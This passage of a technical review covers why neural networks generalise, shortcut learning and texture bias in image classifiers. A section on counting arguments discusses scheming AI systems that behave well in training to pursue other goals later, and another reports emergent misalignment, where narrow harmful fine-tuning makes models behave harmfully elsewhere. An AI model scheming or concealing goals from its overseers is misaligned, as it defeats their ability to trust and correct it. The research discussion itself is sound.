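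This preference is enough to bound the test error of guess and check. If a single draw computes the right function with probability p, the procedure needs at most about 1/p draws on average, since the right function always fits the data. It therefore behaves as if choosing from a list of about 1/p candidates, and the number of examples it needs grows only as ln(1/p). With p equal to one in a million and 1,000 training examples, the standard bound for a finite list gives a test error of at most about 2%, at 95% confidence. The number of weights affects this bound only through p, which plays much the same role as the prior weight P(h) in the bound that Wilson cites.

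Pakman and colleagues conclude from this, it seems rightly, that it makes little sense to say an architecture gives good solutions a large volume in general, because whether a solution generalises depends on the true labels as well as the network. An architecture gives certain simple functions a large volume, which helps when the task has a simple answer of the same kind.

### Sixteen images

The idea that the choice of optimiser may not matter much predates the guess-and-check experiments. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network with eleven gradient methods and two gradient-free ones. All of them generalised far better than a linear model, which the paper attributed largely to the geometry of the loss. Chiang and colleagues went further by testing guess and check, which involves no iterative search. On very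 small tasks, guess and check and other gradient-free methods generalised about as well as SGD, and wider networks appeared to do better under guess and check.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the tie to SGD's starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 for both methods. The scale of the weights matters a lot for SGD but not for guess and check, because multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive number does not change which class it predicts. If every weight in a three-layer network is five times larger, its outputs are 125 times larger. An example that the network gets right by 0.1 is then right by 12.5, and its logistic loss drops from 0.64 to 0.000004. SGD therefore has almost no gradient left as soon as it fits the data, so it stops with a narrow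 margin.

Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to fit the same 16 handwritten 0s and 7s. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted every training image, and the further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. The solutions that SGD tends to find must therefore fill only a small part of the interpolating region on this task.

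Peleg and Hein then varied the network's width, using three architectures and at most 32 training images of two classes. Widening the network improved test accuracy for SGD but left it roughly unchanged for guess and check. The probability that a random network fits the data stayed about the same. SGD reached wider margins as the width grew, which suggests that this benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Chiang and colleagues had seen the opposite trend because they compared networks with similar losses after dividing each output by the norms of the weight matrices. Peleg and Hein argue that this does not put networks of different widths on the same scale. When they instead divided by the network's greatest measured sensitivity to its input, the trend reversed.

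Adding layers made guess and check worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Since depth affected both methods in much the same way, Peleg and Hein attribute its effect to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and results on such small datasets are weak evidence of how deep networks behave on large ones.

### More data, and a way to count solutions

A group using methods from statistical physics has found stronger evidence for the volume hypothesis. They define *entropy* as the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training and test performance. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, studied a small network that separates points on spirals. Among weights with very low training loss, the most common test accuracy was very high, and it was higher in deeper networks.

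*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) extended this to several classification and regression tasks by simulating the weights as particles, with the loss as their energy. At low training loss, the typical solution often generalized as well as or better than the one that well-tuned SGD found. But the advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

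The typical solution may also be more robust. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks sampled by entropy and networks trained with AdamW both learned a modular arithmetic task and then had to memorise noisy examples. The sampled networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW-trained ones dropped to about 75%.

Pakman and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains why these results differ from those of Peleg and Hein. To test this, they needed more than 32 examples, but guess and check is infeasible at that size. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and estimated how many of the possible weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their base network has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights.

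The method, the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, is a random walk through weight space. The walk keeps an estimated count g for each combination of accuracies, starting at 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Propose flipping a few of the weights, typically between three and nine.
2. Accept the change with probability g(current)/g(proposed), or always if that ratio exceeds 1.
3. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands by a factor f, which is 2.718 at first.

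Each visit to a combination makes the walk less likely to return to it, which pushes the walk towards rare combinations. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and continues until f is almost 1. When the visits are equal, the estimates are correct up to a common factor. For example, if one test accuracy has 100 times as many settings as another, the walk visits both equally often only when the estimate for the first is 100 times higher. Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges and exchanged positions, and the longest run took 645 hours.

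Among parameter settings that fit every training example, the number of settings peaks at one test accuracy and falls steeply on either side, so a setting chosen at random would almost certainly have close to that accuracy. The table compares that accuracy with the result of training the base network on MNIST.

| Training examples | Random sampling, % | Full-batch gradient descent, % | Lead of gradient descent, points | SGD, % |
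|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 55.9 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 78.3 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 81.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the dataset grows. The peak in the counts also narrows with more data, which means the interpolating solutions become more alike in test accuracy. The lead shrinks in the same way for a wider network and for the Fashion-MNIST clothing images. For the deeper network on MNIST, however, the lead fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6.

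Some narrowing of the gap in percentage points is expected as both methods approach 100% accuracy, but the ratio of their errors does not always fall with more data. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio for the same network fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Random sampling never overtook gradient descent.

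Dataset size alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the conflict, and network size may matter too. Peleg and Hein found that SGD's lead over guess and check grew with width, and Yang and colleagues found that typical solutions had a greater advantage in narrow networks. Pakman and colleagues saw no such pattern. Compared with their base network, their wider network had a slightly smaller lead on MNIST and a slightly larger one on Fashion-MNIST. But even with 600 images, their base network has about 127 weights per image, so their tests don't cover networks that are small relative to their data.

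Binary weights make the counting possible, but large networks normally train with continuous ones. Gradient descent also cannot make small changes to a weight that must be +1 or −1, so Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which updates ordinary weights and uses only their signs in the network. They combined it with Adam, so the measured lead includes any preference that Adam adds.

### The volume around a trained network

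Networks of practical size are far too large for either method. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead measure the volume of the region around one trained network in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. They move away from the trained weights in a random direction until the predicted probabilities differ from the originals by a set amount, and record the distance r. For a network with N weights, the region's volume is proportional to the average of rᴺ over all directions.

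This average is very hard to estimate. With a million weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another counts 10⁴³²¹ times as much, and random sampling almost always misses the longest directions. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often and correct for this in the average. They estimate curvature from the running average of squared gradients that Adam already stores. Their method produces much larger volume estimates, and these are more accurate because the method is very unlikely to overestimate. It is unknown how far the estimates still fall below the true volumes.

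One study estimated that the probability of drawing weights equivalent to those of Pythia 31M, a small language model, from the starting distribution is about one in 10^(360,000,000). This is compatible with the volume hypothesis, which requires only that bad solutions have even less volume. The study also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each, one of which was deliberately trained to fit the training set but do badly on held-out images. By the end of training, this "poisoned" network occupied a smaller region than the normal one, as the hypothesis predicts, but earlier in training it had occupied a larger one.

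The comparison looks at the volume of one region around each network, but the volume hypothesis is about the total volume of all such regions. Fan, Sandlund and Ko point out that good solutions could take up most of the volume even if each one sits in a small region, as long as there are enough of them. The hypothesis would then be compatible with their finding that networks trained on more data end at sharper minima.

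Scherlis and Belrose also separate two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, training samples weights as Bayesian inference would, in proportion to their starting probability and their fit to the data. They think this is probably false for real networks. Near a minimum, for example, gradient descent shrinks the spread of the weights exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, which leaves them unevenly spread. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which training reaches each low-loss region with a probability proportional to its volume, however it behaves within that region. They conjecture that Adam may generalise worse than SGD because it partly cancels the architecture's bias towards simple functions, but tests of Adam on shortcut features give this mixed support at best.

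### A proof that the answer depends on width and depth

Theorists can settle the question for particular cases of matrix factorisation. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied the recovery of a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, using a product of weight matrices. They compared guess and check with a random draw that ignores the data, and proved that its advantage in predicting the unmeasured part of the matrix shrinks to zero as the width grows. With Gaussian weights, the advantage shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

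In the 2 × 2 example, the three known entries all equal 1. Each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a sum with one term for each hidden unit. With many units, these sums behave like independent Gaussian random numbers, so the three known entries give no information about the fourth, and guess and check fills it with a random number centred on zero. Gradient descent from tiny weights is biased towards low rank, so it fills the entry with a number close to 1. Combined with an earlier theorem on gradient descent in two-layer linear networks, this result gives what Alexander and colleagues believe is the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

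Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction more than all the others, so the product approaches rank 1. If each layer multiplied the ratio of the second singular value to the first by 0.7, only 3% of that ratio would remain after ten layers. Alexander and colleagues proved that when the true matrix has rank 1, the probability that guess and check generalises poorly falls in proportion to one over the depth. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent generally did well at every size.

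These theorems hold only under narrow conditions. The result on width excludes ReLU units and assumes a fixed tolerance for fitting the data. The result on depth requires linear layers and weights rescaled so that their product has length 1. It also seems to contradict Peleg and Hein, who found that extra layers made guess and check worse. The results probably differ because a deep linear network's bias toward rank 1 exactly suits a true matrix of rank 1, whereas nothing guaranteed such a match in Peleg and Hein's image tasks.

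### Why random ReLU networks can generalise

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a positive result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They consider a network with D layers of W units and draw its weights uniformly from all those within a fixed range that fit n training examples to a small tolerance. Suppose that a much smaller network, with d layers of w units, computes the right answer. With high probability, the random network's error rate on new inputs is then at most of order

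wdWD / n

apart from logarithmic factors. An error is an output that misses the right answer by more than the tolerance. Buzaglo and others (2024) had earlier proved a result of this kind for weights restricted to a discrete set of values.

The proof compares the volume of good and bad solutions. It constructs many good ones by placing the small network inside the large one. In each layer, w units reproduce the small network's computation, and the others are idle, with biases negative enough to keep their outputs at zero. Any spare layers pass the values on unchanged. Weights that leave an idle unit multiply zero, so they can take any value. With W = 1,000 and w = 10, a typical layer has a million weights. Only 10,000 must lie in a narrow range, either to carry out the computation or to keep the idle units off, and the other 990,000 are free.

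Over D layers, about wWD weights are constrained. If each must lie in a fraction 1/q of its range, these good solutions fill at least about q^(−wWD) of weight space. A bad network with error rate t or higher, on the other hand, gets n independent training examples right with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is below e^(−tn). On average, bad interpolating solutions therefore fill no more than that fraction of weight space. The chance of drawing one is at most about

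q^(wWD) · e^(−tn)

This becomes small once t exceeds wWD ln(q)/n. In general, ln(q) grows in proportion to d, because slight changes to the small network's weights can compound from layer to layer. This growth adds a factor of d to the rate.

With ten layers in the large network and three in the small one, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, wdWD determines how much data the guarantee requires. Because wdWD grows with W, the bound becomes useless for a fixed dataset once the network is wide enough. The bound is therefore consistent with the failure of guess and check in very wide matrix factorisations, but it does not explain why wider networks often generalise better under SGD.

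The guarantee also weakens when the network must fit wrong labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rate is of order Wε for suitable network and dataset sizes. For a width of 1,000, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could run their sampling rule in practice. The rule is still useful because it has no optimiser, so any generalisation it achieves must come from the architecture and the data.

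### Counting arguments about scheming

The same issue arises in a dispute about *scheming* AI systems, which would behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that a very wide range of goals could lead a system to scheme and earn high reward, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn it, so other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning predicts that networks cannot generalise. Nearly all functions that fit 992 four-digit addition problems get most other sums wrong, yet a network trained on those problems still generalises. One reply to their essay is that simpler functions correspond to more settings of the weights, so counting weights rather than functions does predict generalisation,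 and such a count might still favour schemers. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate how the answer depends on the way one counts. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one draws the chord. Both sides of the dispute depend on whether training selects by number of functions, by volume of weight settings or by something else. The guess-and-check experiments count against selection by number, and the fact that gradient descent often does better than random sampling counts against selection by volume alone. Belrose and Pope are therefore right that a bare count of goals is weak evidence. But this doesn't justify their own estimate that the chance of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. To justify that, they would need to know how much volume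 schemers occupy and whether training favours or disfavours them.

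## Shortcut features: solutions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere

The comparisons between gradient descent and random sampling tested networks on images from the same source as the training images. A network can pass such a test and still fail when conditions change.

### What makes a feature a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates a shortcut with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A fully connected network with three layers easily classifies new pictures that follow this pattern, but it drops to random guessing when position no longer matches shape, because it had learned to use the object's position instead of its shape.

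Position was a *shortcut feature* here because it was predictive in training but not in the new conditions. Unlike an overfitted rule, which already fails on held-out data from the same source, a shortcut fails only on out-of-distribution data. The intended rule works on both. The moons in the example are also smaller than the stars, so a network could count white pixels instead, and only a test with objects of random size would reveal this.

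Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task and the conditions of use. Grass is a shortcut for recognising cows but a good feature for recognising meadows. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the hospitals had different rates of the disease.

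Some shortcuts are fine patterns that people can hardly see, so a shortcut need not be obviously simple. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a shortcut is a rule that agrees with the intended rule on all the training inputs but has a shorter description. For example, if the task is to recognise strings of zeros followed by equally many ones, a shorter rule can be right on every training string but reject every longer string of this kind. That definition suits proofs about description length, but it leaves out cases where the shortcut and the intended feature are equally simple.

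### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Some shortcuts can be explained without implicit bias. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. Their judgement may rely on information missing from the photograph, in which case the most accurate classifier for such photographs has to use the ink. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure and contrast it with *underspecification*, where training could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

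One of the paper's examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with an infection rate β and an infectious period D. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, so both pairs fit the early cases equally well. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infectious under the first pair and 4.5% under the second. Gradient descent finds different pairs from different starting values of D, just as it found different solutions on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

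D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in large networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from the same pretrained weights. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

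| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy across seeds was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's ImageNet accuracy poorly predicted its accuracy on altered images. But every copy lost roughly 56 percentage points on pixelated images, and the seed explains little of that loss. Comparing seeds can reveal only differences among the solutions that one training method reaches, so the spread will be small if every run learns the same shortcut.

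Shortcuts varied between seeds in BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. Their gender associations for various professions differed much more, and the correlation of these associations with the actual share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

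### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

If several features predict the label perfectly, a network could use any or all of them. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues used artificial data to test which ones networks use. On one input coordinate, the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero, so a single cut separates them. On every other coordinate, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. A feature counts as simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces.

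To find out which coordinates a trained network used, researchers shuffled a coordinate's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. They then scored how well the network ranked one class above the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With 249 complex coordinates and one simple one, shuffling all the complex ones left the score at 1, while shuffling only the simple one reduced it to 0.5. Such networks reached 100% accuracy without the simple coordinate, so the network could have learned the complex ones.

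They also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer and a complex coordinate of three bands. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the simple coordinate are about √d times larger than those on the complex one, where d is the number of inputs. This is probably because the two outer bands belong to the same class but lie on opposite sides of zero, so their contributions to the gradient of a hidden unit's weight nearly cancel unless the unit already responds to that coordinate. The network relies on the simple coordinate even when the classes lie much closer together on it, so it ends up with a narrower margin than it could have had.

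In a harder version, the simple coordinate predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex coordinate, now with seven bands, always did. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate and reached about 95% test accuracy. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. The preference for the simple coordinate also hurt in-distribution accuracy.

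The same paper introduced the images that pair a digit with a vehicle. When both halves predicted the label perfectly, four convolutional architectures used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. These networks may still have learned something about the vehicles, as the networks in the later Dominoes test had.

### Gradient starvation

Early learning of one feature can also hold back the others through the loss. With the logistic loss, an example with label y and output f pushes on the weights with a strength proportional to

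1 / (1 + e^(yf))

This is 0.5 at the start, when f is near zero, and 0.0067 once yf has reached 5. If a strong feature alone brings yf to 5, the gradient for every other feature in that example is then 75 times smaller than at the start. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* in a case where common features slow the learning of rarer ones.

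*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Moving the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, made the network ignore the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

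They also proved, for very wide networks and two features that share examples, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The loss in this theorem includes weight decay, so strictly it describes the best solution under an explicit penalty. The theorem supports the idea that features compete, but it doesn't prove anything about the order in which they develop.

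Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalises large outputs instead of large weights, which keeps yf moderate and leaves some gradient for other features. They tested it on telling blond hair from dark in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which only 0.85% of the training images show blond men. With a variant of the penalty that had four settings tuned for the task, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The penalty does not always remove a shortcut. On Colored MNIST, the network still learned colour but gave more weight to the shape of the digit.

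### When a wide margin favours the shortcut

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that the solution training converges to can itself favour the shortcut, so longer training may not correct the imbalance caused by starvation. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was a stable feature that always equalled the label, +1 or −1. Another was a shortcut, ten times larger, whose sign matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise.

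A classifier that used only the stable feature would have classified the training and test data perfectly. Ordinary training reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of about 10⁻⁹, but accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut had the right sign only 10% of the time. Training for 50,000 epochs did not help.

The maximum-margin classifier can rely on the shortcut even when the stable feature would work. Suppose the shortcut has the wrong sign in only one training example. A classifier that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1 to get every example right by at least 1. A weight of 0.15 on the shortcut instead gives 1.5 on every ordinary example and −1.5 on the exception. Small weights on the noise inputs, matched to the exception's own noise, can add 2.5 to the exception while typically changing the other examples by only about 0.14. This classifier's squared weights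 sum to about 0.04, compared with 1 for the stable feature, so its margin is nearly five times as wide. But it has memorised the exception's noise, so it will usually misclassify new exceptions, which have different noise.

Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when exceptions to the shortcut are few enough and both the shortcut's scale and the number of noise inputs are large enough. This can happen even with fewer weights than examples, so having too many weights isn't the cause. Simplicity bias in Shah and colleagues' sense isn't the cause either, because both features are linear. The shortcut's larger scale also makes it faster to learn, so the experiment alone can't show whether the classifier relies on the shortcut because it was learned early or because training ends up favoring wide margins. The theorem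 does cover the effect of favoring wide margins.

As an alternative, they propose training towards equal margins. If there are more examples than inputs and all margins must be equal, the only solution to this problem uses the stable feature alone. They used several loss functions that rise again once an example's margin exceeds a set amount. Spectral decoupling has a similar effect. They argue that this explains its success here better than starvation does, because these data violate an assumption of the starvation theory.

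The table shows accuracy on the worst group in three standard tests, averaged over two runs. Waterbirds pairs land and water birds with land or water backgrounds. CivilComments tests recognition of toxic comments, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut. For the last two rows, the experimenters chose the training settings without labels for the shortcut.

| Training | CelebA, % | Waterbirds, % | CivilComments, % |
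|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Ordinary, no shortcut labels | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Spectral decoupling, no shortcut labels | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

The improvement on CelebA is much smaller here than the earlier jump from 40% to 83%, mainly because ordinary training does better. Puli and colleagues found that learning rate and weight decay alone could change ordinary training's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, so part of the earlier gain may have come from a weak baseline.

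### Predictive features and available features

In all these examples, networks preferred a feature for reasons other than how well it predicted the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how accurately it indicates the training labels, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. They varied the two independently in artificial data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right at most that often. They made the shortcut more available by scaling it up. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no excess reliance.

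When the less accurate feature was amplified enough, networks relied more on it than on the more accurate one. In one example, the excess reliance was 0.53. This excess increased with depth and was greater in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in linear networks. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where both colours indicated the class, ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger object, even when it was less predictive.

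For very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, their theory predicts greater reliance on the feature with the larger product aμ. Here a is the feature's amplification, and μ is the distance of each class's mean from zero, which is larger for more predictive features. A feature that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28. The network should therefore rely more on the less accurate feature once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The proof uses several approximations and establishes only which feature the network relies on more, not that the difference is large.

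Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The difference is probably that no line separates the classes in Hermann's data. The logistic loss then has a finite minimum, and if a feature is ten times larger, a weight ten times smaller gives exactly the same predictions. A line separates the classes in Puli's data, so the margin determines which solution training finds, and scale matters because a large feature needs only a small weight.

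Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in Waterbirds photographs. As the background became more predictive of the label in training, ResNet-18 relied on it more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds. A preference for texture over shape in image classifiers may have a similar explanation, since texture can cover much of an image.

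### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions, and different goals can earn the same reward during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

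When the coin was moved to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent stays capable in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. A confused agent would also score badly, but it would not avoid the obstacles and reach the end of the level so competently.

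The coin score alone can hide the problem, because an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident. In a replication for *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins. A simple program that chose rightward moves at random collected 55.50%, and the small difference could come from the trained agent avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. In a third game, agents earned points by opening chests, and keys were useful only for opening them. When keys were plentiful, an agent trained where they were scarce still collected all of them before opening the remaining chests.

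In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another replication, in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the first maze game of Langosco and colleagues, where the goal was always near one corner, the agent needed a much larger range of goal positions before it stopped using location.

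It is less certain why the agent learned to "go right". Langosco and colleagues suggest that such substitutes are easier to learn or are rewarded more often, but they did not measure ease of learning separately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead examines the training objective. If only one level in a thousand has a displaced coin, ignoring such coins lowers the average reward by at most 0.1%, so an agent can be nearly optimal with the wrong goal. The paper proposes minimising the agent's largest *regret* in any one situation, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward. Ignoring displaced coins then produces high regret even if they are rare, and the paper proves that approximately solving this problem prevents goal misgeneralisation.

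### Narrow and general solutions in language models

Fine-tuning gives a language model further training on a small, specialised dataset. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model also behave harmfully on unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports this in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. Training a single rank-1 adapter, a small addition to the model's weights that acts along one direction, was enough to produce it. Most experts surveyed before the discovery became public had not expected it.

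A model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one domain could in principle fit them by behaving harmfully only in that domain. The examples don't require the more general solution of behaving harmfully elsewhere too, so one question is whether training tends to find it anyway. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for an alternative to the general solution by fine-tuning one model on one domain with 29 learning-rate schedules. None gave clearly better behaviour on unrelated questions at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that the schedule has little influence on which solution training reaches, though other models, optimisers or penalties might give different results.

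The original model's internal activity on a test question also predicted how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. Some of the preference therefore seems to come from pretraining, which sets the weights that fine-tuning starts from.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reasons to doubt how stable the general solution is. A few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in response length between the datasets. When the lengths were matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A model's broad behaviour after fine-tuning can therefore depend on a superficial property of the examples, and need not reflect a strong preference for general harm.

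### Is simplicity bias to blame?

Shah and colleagues suggest that simplicity bias may cause many failures on new data, because shortcuts are often simple. But in their experiment, shuffling the simple coordinate made the network fail, while shuffling the other 249 had no effect. The same bias would have made the network robust if the complex coordinates had been the unreliable ones. Likewise, SGD's reliance on the digit's shape helped it when the shortcut was a faint pixel. Pezeshki and colleagues also expect gradient starvation to protect against overfitting when the strongest features remain reliable.

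The strength of the bias also depends on the training method. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on strings of 50 bits, where a rule involving eight bits always gave the right label and a single other bit agreed with it most of the time. Adam reached 97.9% test accuracy and SGD 89.6%, at about the same training loss. For real images, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a frequency-based measure of the bias and considers its role in different types of task separately, rather than assuming that it always helps.

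*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible, counting both the rule and the corrections to its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the intended rule gives a shorter total description after roughly 3,100 examples. If the shortcut makes no mistakes in training, its description remains the shorter one, however much data of the same kind is added.

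Real networks do not always switch when this calculation predicts they will. In the harder test by Shah and colleagues, networks kept using the 95% feature even with enough data to learn the perfect features. Still, the calculation helps explain why examples where a shortcut fails are far more useful than additional examples where it works. A million more CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end would give an agent no reason to prefer the coin, but moving the coin in one level out of fifty was enough to change what the agent learned.

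## Texture and shape in image classifiers

An image classifier can identify an object by its shape or by its surface texture, and researchers have studied this choice between features more closely than most. In an ordinary photograph, both features indicate the same label, so a network can correctly classify a cat from either its outline or its fur.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures to make 1,280 of these *cue-conflict* images in 16 categories, using style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the textures of another. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly.

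People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. For networks trained on ImageNet, the figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

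Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether ResNet-50 could learn shape at all. They built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting while keeping its label, so that texture no longer predicted the label. To check this, they used a version of ResNet-50 that processes only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and has no information about how the patches fit together. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of images in ImageNet but only 10.0% in Stylized-ImageNet.

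The ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0% accuracy when trained and tested on the stylised images, and its share of shape answers on the cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn to classify mainly by texture or mainly by shape. The network trained on stylised images also transferred better, reaching 82.6% on ordinary photographs, whereas the network trained on photographs reached only 16.4% on stylised images.

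### The shape-bias score

Most later studies summarise the test with one number:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

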